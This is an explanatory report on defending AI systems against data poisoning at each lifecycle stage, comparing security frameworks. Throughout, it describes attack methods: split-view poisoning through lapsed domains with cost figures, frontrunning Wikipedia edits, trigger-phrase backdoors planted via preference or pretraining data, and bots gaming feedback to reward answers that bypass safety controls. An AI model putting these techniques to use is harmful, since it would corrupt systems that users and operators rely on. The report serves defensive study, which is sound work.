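# Defences against data poisoning by lifecycle stage: training data, drift and live feedback

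## How data can corrupt an AI system before and after release

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of data that an AI system learns from, to make the system behave as the attacker wants. It works because a training program derives a machine-learning model's behaviour from examples, and those examples often come from strangers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and security agencies from several allied countries concluded in *AI Data Security* (2025) that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic.

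NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn language by talking with users, and users taught it offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, counts Tay among the poisonings already carried out in practice. The worm-signature attack is an example of corrupted training data, and Tay of corrupted live feedback. A third class of threat, drift, occurs when the world changes after a system is released, and it usually involves no attacker.

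### One assistant, from data collection to live use

A travel company that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions, for example, will usually start with a language model that another firm has pretrained rather than build one from scratch.

Pretraining sets the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. The developer gathers text, mostly from the internet, and a training program gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. No one reads a collection of that size, and outsiders wrote nearly all of it. An attacker can get text into it by editing a public page shortly before the developer copies it, or by buying a lapsed web domain to which a published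 dataset still points. The travel company inherits the result and generally has no way to inspect it.

Fine-tuning changes the parameters again by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, in this case customer questions paired with good answers. Outside data enters through whoever writes or supplies the examples, and through old support conversations if the company reuses them.

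Preference training then moves the assistant towards answers that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score *r*. Usually the developer trains it so that the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

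A dishonest rater does damage indirectly, because a false comparison distorts the scoring model, which is then used to rate many answers that no rater saw. NIST notes that developers often recruit many people for this work, and it cites research in which poisoned preference data caused a model to give forbidden answers to any request that included a particular phrase.

At release the parameters stop changing, at least for a while, but data keeps arriving. Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's support assistant, which draws on a knowledge base of customer guides, internal policies, reservation details and historical cases. Other assistants keep a long-term memory of earlier conversations. These documents and memories are stored context, which the system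 reads when answering and which affects the output without changing any parameter. Anyone who can edit a help page the assistant reads, or talk it into saving a false note, can therefore corrupt its answers.

The last entry point is live feedback: the ratings, corrections, behaviour or environmental results that a deployed system collects and later learns from or stores. In an Airbnb pilot, 40 support workers used an AI assistant on more than 5,000 cases. The assistant offered two draft replies, and the worker marked the better one, recorded whether they had used it and why, scored the documents behind it, and named any missing documents. Airbnb fed these annotations back into the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Updating the models took weeks, compared with three months under the older offline process.

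Airbnb's feedback comes from support staff, so an outsider would have to go through them to corrupt it. NVIDIA's internal assistant, the subject of *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), collects feedback from the people who ask it questions. A public service might accept ratings from anyone with an account.

### Why deletion cures stored context and not parameters

A false document in a knowledge base is a separate entry with its own identifier. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who slips a falsified record into a medical assistant's long-term memory. When a clinician later asks about a dose, the assistant consults the record and gives a dangerously wrong answer. The paper recommends logging every write to memory with its author, and tagging each response with the identifiers of the memory entries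 used to produce it. An operator can then trace the bad answer to the record and delete it, so that later answers no longer draw on it.

Deleting the false record does not correct answers already given, and it misses copies. The assistant may have summarised the record in a second note, or the company may have put the conversation into a training set, in which case the corruption has moved into the model's parameters.

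Removing a poisoned file from the dataset after training does not change the model. The file's effect cannot be deleted from the model as a separate entry either, because each training example slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and later examples change the same ones again. More training on clean data does not reliably remove the effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained language models from scratch with poisoned text in the data, then applied fine-tuning and preference training. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of their four attacks to persist measurably, and an attack that made the model useless persisted at 0.001%. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

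That leaves the owner with two dependable remedies, retraining the model without the poisoned data or rolling back to parameters saved before the poison arrived. Rolling back also discards whatever the model has since learned from clean data. Both remedies require knowing which data were bad, or at least when they came in.

This last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining from scratch worked poorly when the defender had identified 80% or less of the poisoned examples, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. In the tests in *Potion* (2024), where the defender had found anywhere from a single poisoned sample to all of them, full retraining removed 40.68% of the poison's effect. A specialised unlearning method, which removes the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch, removed 93.72%.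 Retraining falls short because the new model still trains on any poison the defender missed.

Unlearning methods vary in how well they work, though. *MUBox* (2025) covers the easier case, in which the owner has already identified the poisoned data. Even then, two of the methods tested kept the model accurate but barely unlearned the poisoned examples. The *Potion* and *MUBox* figures come from image classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to a language model, but the point about missed poison should.

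### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the victim trains a model on *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*ₚ, where *D* contains the clean samples and *D*ₚ the attacker's samples, in the notation of Cinà and colleagues. Types of attack differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change, and therefore in which inputs the trained model gets wrong.

- **Availability poisoning** degrades the model on inputs in general, until it is no longer worth using. Researchers attacked a spam filter this way by sending spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block real messages.
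- **Targeted poisoning** changes the output for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A rival might plant false statements in the travel assistant's training data so that it misstates the refund terms of one particular hotel.
- **A backdoor** is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image carrying the patch.

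A backdoor asks more of the attacker, who must get the trigger into the training data and later into a live input as well. In return it is much harder to find. Availability poisoning shows up in ordinary accuracy measurements because it damages everything. A backdoored model can pass the same tests, since nobody testing normal cases will happen to include the trigger. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a security community's open guide to AI security, adds that a reviewer cannot read the backdoor off the parameters, which make no sense to the human eye. (OWASP uses "targeted" and "backdoor" as names for the same thing, so the terms need some care when comparing sources.)

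### Drift and live feedback

Drift is change over time in a deployed system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the travel company shortens its free-cancellation period in June, an assistant that learned the old rule will start giving wrong answers, even though nobody has changed the assistant. The NSA and its partners call the resulting degradation "natural and expected". Their examples include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a corporate merger that changes who opens which files, causing a security system to flag ordinary work as an intrusion.

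Drift matters for poisoning because operators usually respond to it by retraining on recent data, which an attacker can supply. NIST describes this problem in systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant because its normal signals change as it operates. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so it misses the real attack later. Distinguishing slow poisoning from natural drift is a separate statistical problem.

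In feedback poisoning, an attacker deliberately manipulates live feedback to change a system's later behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that learns from ratings which flight providers customers prefer. An attacker's network of automated accounts gives five stars whenever the program picks a particular overpriced scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate provider. Over time, the program starts to favour the scam provider.

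Feedback need not come from people. In another of their examples, a coding assistant chooses software libraries by their recorded success rate, and an attacker falsifies the record so that secure libraries appear to fail. Both examples are hypothetical, but the mechanism is general. *WAPP* (2026) describes it in web firewalls, where learning from live traffic makes the training population part of the attack surface.

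Poisoned feedback, such as fake ratings given to a travel program, can end up in stored data or in the model itself. If the program keeps its preferences in a table of provider scores, the operator can delete the fake ratings and recompute the table. Once the ratings have gone into a model update, the operator has to retrain the model or roll it back to an earlier version.

### Two meanings of "training time"

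"Training time" can mean the months before a model's release or any moment at which data changes its parameters. NIST follows the first meaning when it separates a training stage from a deployment stage, by which point the model is already trained. The NSA and its partners use the wider meaning when they advise organisations to clean their data before each round of training, fine-tuning "or any other process that adjusts model parameters". They also recommend fresh verification every time new data or user feedback enters the model.

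Classifying a defence by when it runs or by what it protects gives the same answer for a model that its owner trains once and never updates, but not for Airbnb's assistant. Well after release, a support worker marks a preferred reply, and that mark later helps to change the model's parameters. A filter that checks the mark before retraining runs after release but protects training, so people who agree on what the filter does could still disagree about which stage it belongs to.

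From here on, "training time" has its wider meaning, which is more useful for judging defences. "Development phase" is narrower and means the calendar period before release. "Runtime" is the period in which a deployed system receives inputs and produces outputs. Training time and runtime can overlap, since an assistant may be answering customers while its next version trains on last week's ratings.

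### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects, limits or reverses a harm. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), sorts controls by when they act relative to a security incident. Preventive controls aim to stop the incident from occurring, detective controls act when it occurs, and corrective controls act afterwards.

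For the travel assistant, one preventive defence is a rule that only named staff may edit the knowledge base. A detective defence is an alert that fires when five-star ratings for one provider suddenly multiply and all come from one range of internet addresses. Corrective defences include deleting a false memory and restoring last month's parameters.

Whether a defence against poisoning is called detection or prevention depends on what counts as the incident. A filter that finds suspicious ratings and discards them before the next retraining detects an attack on the data and prevents a change to the model. The same is true of an update gate, a set of checks that new data or a newly trained model must pass before it replaces the current version.

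OWASP notes that checking the quality of training data cannot help a model that has already learned from it. Some repairs are still possible, such as further training on clean data or pruning, which removes parts of the network that the model's normal work does not need. The company can also roll back to the earlier version of the model if it kept a copy.

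## How security frameworks divide the threats and controls

Several public security frameworks cover the gaming of an AI assistant's ratings, but each classifies it differently. OWASP lists fake reviews among the threats to development, while a catalogue written for deployed applications puts false feedback under three separate headings. The classifications differ because some frameworks sort threats by the kind of risk, and others by where the attacker acts, the effect on the system, or who has access. Each method is useful, but each leads to a different set of controls.

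### The NSA guidance: three risks across six stages

The NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners organised their May 2025 guidance around three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. They mapped each area to the six lifecycle stages of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: planning and design, data collection, model building, verification, deployment, and operation.

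Supply chain risks apply at all six stages, and maliciously modified data is a risk at every stage except planning. Drift is a risk only at deployment and operation. All three therefore apply once an assistant is answering customers, so knowing the stage does not help tell them apart. The agencies offer a rule of thumb for distinguishing drift from an attack, based on how suddenly performance changes.

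The supply chain and maliciously modified data categories also overlap. The agencies discuss deliberate attacks that use lapsed web domains or last-minute edits to public pages under the supply chain, but false information planted in training sets under maliciously modified data. The second heading also covers accidental duplicates, missing metadata and statistical bias, none of which requires malice. The three areas work well enough as a checklist of what can go wrong with data, but one incident can easily fall under two of them.

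The agencies cover live feedback under verification rather than giving it its own heading. They ask organisations to handle user feedback to the same security standards as training data, and to digitally sign the datasets they use for RLHF so that later changes can be detected. In effect, they treat feedback as training data that arrives late. This is reasonable for ratings used for retraining, but it fits less well where a program adjusts a table of provider scores after every rating and never retrains a model.

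Some controls address more than one kind of risk. Ten general practices, from tracking where data came from to deleting it securely, apply whatever the risk. The guidance lists combining several models both as a defence against poisoning, because the poison may reach only some of them, and as a way to cope with drift.

### Why OWASP files fake reviews under development

The *AI Security Overview* in OWASP AI Exchange's continuously edited guide divides threats into three types. Development-time threats arise while a team obtains data and trains or acquires a model. Input threats come from people who use the running model, such as those who write instructions that mislead it. The third type covers other attacks on the running system, such as stealing the inputs that users send to it.

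Data poisoning belongs to the development-time group. OWASP lists several ways to carry it out, such as breaking into the database that holds the training data, or creating fake accounts and posting positive reviews so that the system recommends a product more often. An attacker who posts fake reviews uses the live service as any customer would and never touches the development environment. This attack counts as development-time only because the reviews are later used as training data.

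OWASP handles the mismatch through exceptions. If a model keeps learning after release, OWASP asks operators to protect the newly gathered examples as carefully as the original training set. It also advises separating sensitive data into restricted areas, including one for training data collected in operation. But the overview's table of engineering activities lists user feedback among the artifacts of operating a system, alongside incidents and rollback procedures. Readers will therefore look for feedback under operation if they start from the table, but under development if they start from the threat.

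OWASP also counts manipulation of the documents that an assistant looks up as data poisoning, reasoning that these documents control the model's behaviour just as training data does. The OWASP AI Exchange treats an agent's memory similarly where it acts as a "de facto training-like data source". This grouping is sensible for prevention, since access controls and integrity checks work similarly on a document store and a training set. It is less helpful for recovery, since deleting poisoned data works for stored context but not for a trained model.

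OWASP also labels each control by time. It labels data quality checks "pre-training" and labels pruning a model or fine-tuning it on clean data "post-training", but it classes all of these as development-time controls. Since a company could prune its model a year after release, "development-time" here seems to describe the kind of engineering work more than when it happens.

These threats do not include drift. OWASP considers false data that enters a training set by accident to be outside the scope of security, and the overview mentions drift in behaviour as something operators should be able to detect.

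NIST's scheme is more formal than OWASP's but gives a similar result. It classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. It places poisoning in the training stage. In the deployment stage it places attacks that extract private information and evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a finished model gives a wrong output.

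With five dimensions, one attack can appear in several places. NIST's index for predictive systems lists model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model rather than its data, under availability, integrity and supply chain attacks. The index has no entry for live feedback. A fake rating meets NIST's definition of data poisoning only once somebody trains a model on it. NIST leaves out failures that occur without an attacker, including ordinary drift.

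### Feedback in three of fourteen categories

Zhang and colleagues list 14 threats to applications built on language models in their February 2026 paper on monitoring. The earlier examples of fake flight ratings and a falsified medical record came from the same paper. They took their classification of threats from a technical reference that had not yet been published in Singapore.

Singapore has since published it as TR 147:2026, an 85-page document offered for sale. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's list, *Singapore IT standards established*, included the reference by 7 July 2026. Because the paper came first, the final text may divide the threats differently or cover more topics. The overview of the Information Technology Standards Committee's *Cybersecurity practices for large language model applications* (2026) addresses organisations that develop, deploy, integrate or maintain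 these systems, and it lists datasets and model files among the sources of risk. Zhang and colleagues excluded training-stage attacks from their paper, so the absence of ordinary training-data poisoning from their list does not indicate that Singapore's committee regards poisoning as a deployment problem.

Feedback turns up in three of the 14 categories:

- Response manipulation is the gradual distortion of outputs over many interactions. One form is "feedback gaming", in which automated accounts reward permissive answers and penalise refusals until the assistant leans towards complying.
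- Live data poisoning is the manipulation of data that a system takes in while it runs. The fake flight ratings belong here, along with planted documents and falsified performance records.
- Model drift is a change in behaviour over time, whether natural or hostile. In one example an attacker gives high ratings to answers that bypass safety controls and leak internal information, and later updates teach the model to produce more of them.

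The examples under response manipulation and model drift describe nearly the same attack, in which false ratings teach a system that unsafe answers are good. The categories differ in what a defender would notice, which might be odd answers, odd data or a slow change in behaviour. This division makes some sense in a paper about monitoring, where Zhang and colleagues attach a set of warning signals to each route of attack. They acknowledge that some routes span several categories. The division makes less sense for a company deciding who is responsible, since one batch of fake ratings could end up with three different teams.

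It could even reach a fourth. Under live model poisoning, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who corrupts a data source used for automated fine-tuning, after which the new parameters go live without human review. If the data source were a store of user ratings, this would also be feedback poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues also define drift much more broadly than the NSA does. The agencies contrast drift with attack, but Zhang and colleagues include both a change in customers' questions after a product launch and a campaign that floods a public assistant with slanted phrases. They also include a faulty refresh that fills a legal assistant's document index with outdated case law. In that example, only the stored context has changed, not the users' questions or the law.

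The eight stages in Zhang and colleagues' paper are steps in handling a single request, from the user's first prompt through tool calls to the delivered answer, so they need care when compared with the stages in the other papers. Placing the fake flight ratings at stages 1 and 5 shows where to watch for them, but not whether anyone later uses them to change the model's parameters.

### Thirty-two stages and a loop between them

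*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) criticises most lifecycle models for following the engineers' workflow and so grouping together activities that face different attackers. Its own model starts a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what they could reach, or how they would reach it.

This produces 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and 12 for the application. Twelve operational functions and nine governance categories cut across the layers. None of the dozen earlier frameworks and studies in their comparison has more than 13 stages, and they count two phases for NIST.

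In their worked example, Batzolis and colleagues treat fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences as separate stages, although both fall within "model building" in the NSA's scheme. They separate them because a company would need to vet different people and check different data at each stage. The people who curate the example answers could corrupt them, while those who rank answers or train the reward model could corrupt the preferences.

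The model includes a continuous feedback loop from the application layer to the data layer, and the paper warns that hostile feedback can enter the training set through it. The loop has no stage of its own. Responsibility for it is split between feedback collection in the application layer, data sourcing in the data layer, and an operational function that integrates human feedback. Drift detection is another operational function. Model updates have their own stage in the distribution layer because they tend to spread automatically and often without manual review.

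The feedback loop does not fit the paper's rule neatly. Batzolis and colleagues distinguish end users, who have legitimate accounts, from outsiders, insiders and supply-chain intermediaries. The defences they pair with end users are input validation, output filtering and permission control, all of which act on the running application. A customer who submits fake ratings is an end user, but the damage may occur in the next training run, where an output filter cannot prevent it. Dividing the loop into collection, sourcing and integration suggests an owner for each part, but not who should check that the parts work together.

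They describe their rule as a guiding heuristic, and they derived the stages by analysing earlier literature rather than counting incidents. It is still unclear whether 32 stages help a security team more than six do.

### Stage labels in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue sorts attacks by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, and poisoning appears under more than one. An attacker may poison a model while preparing a later attack, or leave poisoned training data behind to keep a foothold in the victim's systems. Neither tactic is tied to a particular phase of the system's life.

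The defences in ATLAS are easier to place in the lifecycle because PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, shows them with lifecycle labels. *Sanitize Training Data* has three: Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, and Monitoring and Maintenance. The third label fits because the description calls for cleaning the data before training and then repeatedly for an "active learning" model, which keeps learning from newly labelled examples.

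PromptRiskDB's *Monitoring and Maintenance AI Mitigations* groups ten defences under that label. At least one defence, the logging of AI telemetry, also has a deployment label. Giving a defence several labels avoids having to choose between training and operation, but it provides less information, because a label indicates when a defence is relevant without identifying the data it inspects or the component it protects.

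### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the other schemes, the EU's AI Act is law. Article 15 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and education. A travel company's customer assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires resilience to errors and faults, including those that come from the system's operating environment. For systems that continue to learn after release, it also requires reducing the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool that learns from past hires it recommended could create such a loop without anyone attacking it.

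Paragraph 5 concerns security and covers two kinds of poisoning. It describes data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data set, and model poisoning as manipulation of pretrained components used in training. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

Coordinated fake ratings fit partly under both paragraph 4 and paragraph 5. They exploit a feedback loop, but paragraph 4 is about feedback from a system's own biased outputs. If the provider trains on the ratings, they become an attack on training data under paragraph 5, although that paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which describes an intruder better than a registered customer who lies. Neither paragraph mentions drift by name, though the duty to withstand errors arising from the environment arguably covers it.

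As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI inside products that already need safety approval a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the consolidated text before relying on the original dates.

Batzolis and colleagues match provisions of the Act and two other governance frameworks to the layers of their model. The excerpt they print from this mapping assigns Article 10, on data governance, to the data layer and does not include Article 15. Of the 11 provisions in the data and model layers, they class ten as provisions that shape decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 provisions assigned to later points require evidence, such as documentation and logs. Batzolis and colleagues take this to mean that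 regulators see least where poisoning does its most lasting damage, though they accept that other analysts might assign some provisions differently.

### The placements side by side

| Framework | How it draws its lines | Corrupted training data | Drift | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | Area of risk, mapped to six stages | Supply chain, or maliciously modified data | Separate area, at deployment and operation | No area of its own; same standards as training data |
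| OWASP | Where the attacker acts, with exceptions for how the data is used | Development-time data poisoning | Not a threat; something to detect in operation | Development-time data poisoning, if it feeds training |
| NIST | System type, stage, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Poisoning at the training stage | Out of scope when no attacker is involved | No entry; data poisoning once someone trains on it |
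| Zhang and colleagues | Threats to a deployed application, largely by effect | Out of scope before deployment | Model drift, natural or hostile | Response manipulation, live data poisoning and model drift |
| Batzolis and colleagues | Attacker, exposed artifact and means of access | Stages in the data and model layers | An operational function | Split between feedback collection, data sourcing and feedback integration |
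| MITRE | Attacker's tactic; defences also have stage labels in PromptRiskDB's copy | Several tactics; cleaning during data preparation | Outside a catalogue of attacks, unless an attacker causes it | Repeated cleaning, under Monitoring and Maintenance |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Legal duty | Paragraph 5 | Not named; arguably paragraph 4 | Paragraph 4 for biased loops, paragraph 5 for attacks on training data |

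### Five cases

To show which sorting rules are useful, the table below sorts five travel assistant cases by where the problem enters, whether anyone intends it, what it alters and who can do something about it.

| Case | Entry point | Intent | What is altered | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web page | Text collected for pretraining | Deliberate | The model's parameters | The dataset's curator and the model's developer; the travel company only through its choice of supplier |
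| Seasonal shift | Customers' questions | None | Nothing inside the system | The travel company, by updating the assistant |
| Coordinated ratings | The rating button | Deliberate | Stored ratings, then a score table or the parameters | Whoever collects the ratings, and later whoever trains on them |
| Planted memory | A conversation, or a document the assistant reads | Deliberate | Stored context | Whoever runs the memory store |
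| Tampered update | The model store or the update pipeline | Deliberate | The parameters | The model's supplier and the team that releases updates |

Intent is the least useful column for telling the five cases apart, because it only separates the seasonal shift from the other four. It is also the hardest column for a defender to fill in, since a sudden run of low ratings might come from a hostile campaign or from a bad week for one airline.

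The seasonal shift is also the only case in which every file in the system is intact. In December, customers stop asking about beach hotels and start asking about ski transfers, and an assistant that learned mostly from summer questions does worse. Both the NSA and Zhang and colleagues have a heading that covers this shift. A company working only from NIST's taxonomy or OWASP's list of threats could address every item and still miss it.

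If a developer copied the poisoned web page into a pretraining set, the poison is in the model's parameters and the travel company can do little to remove it. If the assistant looks up the same page while answering a customer, the page is stored context, and the company can block it the same day. The NSA's supply chain heading fits the pretraining case best. Zhang and colleagues, who cover only deployment, would put the lookup under live data poisoning, or under prompt injection if the page contained hidden instructions.

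The frameworks disagree most about coordinated ratings, mainly because a rating passes through several states. A five-star rating starts as a message from a customer's account, becomes a row in a database and may later become a training example. OWASP and NIST classify it by what it eventually becomes. Zhang and colleagues classify it by its effects and so list it several times, whereas Batzolis and colleagues follow it from one stage to the next. Their approach is probably the most useful to a company that wants to know whom to contact.

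The planted memory does not fit easily into any of the three classes. It changes no parameters, so it is not strictly corrupted training data, and it is not drift. It counts as live feedback if it arrived as a user's "correction" that the assistant saved, but it is hard to call it feedback if it came from a document the assistant was summarising. Zhang and colleagues classify the case as response manipulation. OWASP links persistent memory to data poisoning, and the closest entry in NIST's index is probably indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the model through content it reads.

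A tampered update may involve no poisoned data. An attacker with access to the store where a company keeps its models can swap one file for another, which NIST would call model poisoning. Zhang and colleagues call it live model poisoning, and Batzolis and colleagues would place it in the registry or updates stage, depending on where the swap happened. An attacker could achieve a similar result by corrupting the examples used to produce the update. A digital signature exposes a file swapped after signing, but it does not detect a model trained on bad examples, because the company's own pipeline produces that model and signs it as genuine.

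### Which frameworks support a three-way split

The categories of corrupted training data, drift and live feedback can overlap because each is defined by a different criterion. "Training data" describes what the data is for, "drift" describes a change over time, and "live feedback" describes where the data comes from. A slow campaign of fake ratings is live feedback when it arrives and training data when the company retrains, and it may look like drift to the people watching the assistant's performance.

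None of these frameworks divides threats and controls exactly into training data, drift and live feedback. The NSA guidance has the closest structure, with three areas that include drift, but it has the supply chain in place of feedback. Batzolis and colleagues give the strongest support in substance, because their model treats data sourcing, drift detection and feedback collection as separate units, though they would be unlikely to limit the split to three parts. Article 15 partly supports the split, because it covers feedback loops and data poisoning in different paragraphs, but it does not name drift and refers to a different kind of feedback loop.

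Zhang and colleagues' classification is evidence against separating training data, drift and live feedback. It has separate headings for live data poisoning and drift, but puts feedback under both. The NIST and OWASP classifications are also evidence against the split, because they treat feedback as data poisoning once someone trains on it and leave out ordinary drift. ATLAS similarly labels a single defence as covering both the original training data and whatever a model learns from later.

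The case for a separate class is stronger for drift than for live feedback. The frameworks that omit drift do so because they cover only threats from attackers, while the NSA and its partners, who consider data risks more broadly, treat it separately. The case for separating live feedback rests mostly on who can act. The travel company can see a rating arrive, look up the account that sent it and hold the rating back for a week. It can do none of this with a web page that another firm copied into a pretraining set two years earlier.

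## Controls on training data before a model is trained

Before a poisoned web page can affect a model, a curator has to pick the site and copy the page, and a developer has to download the collection, filter it and train on it, sometimes years later. Either of them could keep the page out of the training data. The travel company depends on these firms for pretraining data, but it can apply the same controls to the questions and answers it uses for fine-tuning.

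### Choosing sources and recording them

The easiest control is to leave out doubtful sources. The NSA and its partners advise developers to use authoritative sources where they can. They say an organisation without the resources to check text crawled from the open web should avoid it until some form of trust infrastructure exists. Developers of large language models are unlikely to follow this advice, because they would struggle to find trillions of tokens anywhere else. The agencies also suggest relying on consensus, for example by keeping an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker then has to control many sites instead of one. However, this rule can exclude rare information, since the only page about a small hotel may be the hotel's own.

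Later stages of training may not remove poison introduced during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining text survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, and at that share the attack worked better on larger models. The paper recommends preferring trusted sources, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poison.

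A provenance record lists where each item came from, who changed it and when. The NSA and its partners want this record in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If an engineer permanently crops an image, for example, the cropped version goes in as a new entry. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and aborts the run if the check fails.

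Provenance records help most after someone has found poison in the training data, and do little to keep it out. Retraining works poorly when the defender has identified only some of the poisoned examples, as the unlearning experiments described earlier showed. With good records, the owner can remove everything that came from a bad supplier, including poison that nobody has recognised.

Good records are uncommon, however. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. A record can also be accurate even when the document it describes is false. The NSA and its partners note that content credentials, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits, help to establish authenticity but not whether the content is true.

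### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if a downloaded file's hash matches the one the curator published, the developer has the same bytes that the curator hashed.

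A file can match its published hash and still be poisoned, because every later check will pass if an attacker poisoned the page before the curator computed the hash. The check also misses tampering by an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash. The curator can guard against this second attack by digitally signing the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact list. A dishonest employee with access to the private key can still sign a list that covers poisoned files, and the signature will be valid.

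Hash matching compares bytes, not meaning. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that small differences in wording give two training sequences very different hashes even if they mean the same thing. A blocklist of hashes for known poisoned documents would miss a copy with one extra space.

The hash of a dataset does not show that a developer trained on it. A travel company that receives a model and a signed list of data from its supplier has to trust that the model was trained on that data. Cryptographers are trying to replace this trust with proofs of training. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than the computation of a single answer, because it runs for a long time, carries information from step to step and often involves randomness. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some existing certificates work only for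 tiny models. Its own method checks a random sample of the training computation and can provide evidence that a developer did *not* use a given dataset. Such evidence would be useful to a customer who has just learned that a public dataset was poisoned.

### Split-view poisoning: when a link changes

Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files. Instead, the curator publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images from the original sites. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the developer may not receive what the curator saw, because domain registrations lapse and whoever buys a lapsed domain can put any image at the old address. They called this attack split-view poisoning.

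At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its curators took to collect it.

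To find out whether anyone still downloaded images from these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset they studied and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel the chosen picture 60% of the time. They also checked two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

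Hashes let a developer detect images that have changed since a dataset was collected. The curator publishes a hash of each image as it was at collection, and the developer discards any download that does not match. This can discard a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 62%, most of which the site owners had presumably just resized or re-encoded. A perceptual hash, which is similar for images that look alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

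Hashes protect a dataset only if the people who download it check them. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first release had none.

### Frontrunning poisoning and the 6.5% estimate

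Wikipedia publishes a complete copy of its English edition twice a month, and many developers train on these copies. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying process was regular enough to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article shortly before that time, and the edit stays in the copy even if moderators undo it on the live site minutes later. Comparing hashes doesn't detect the attack, because every developer downloads the same poisoned copy and every hash matches.

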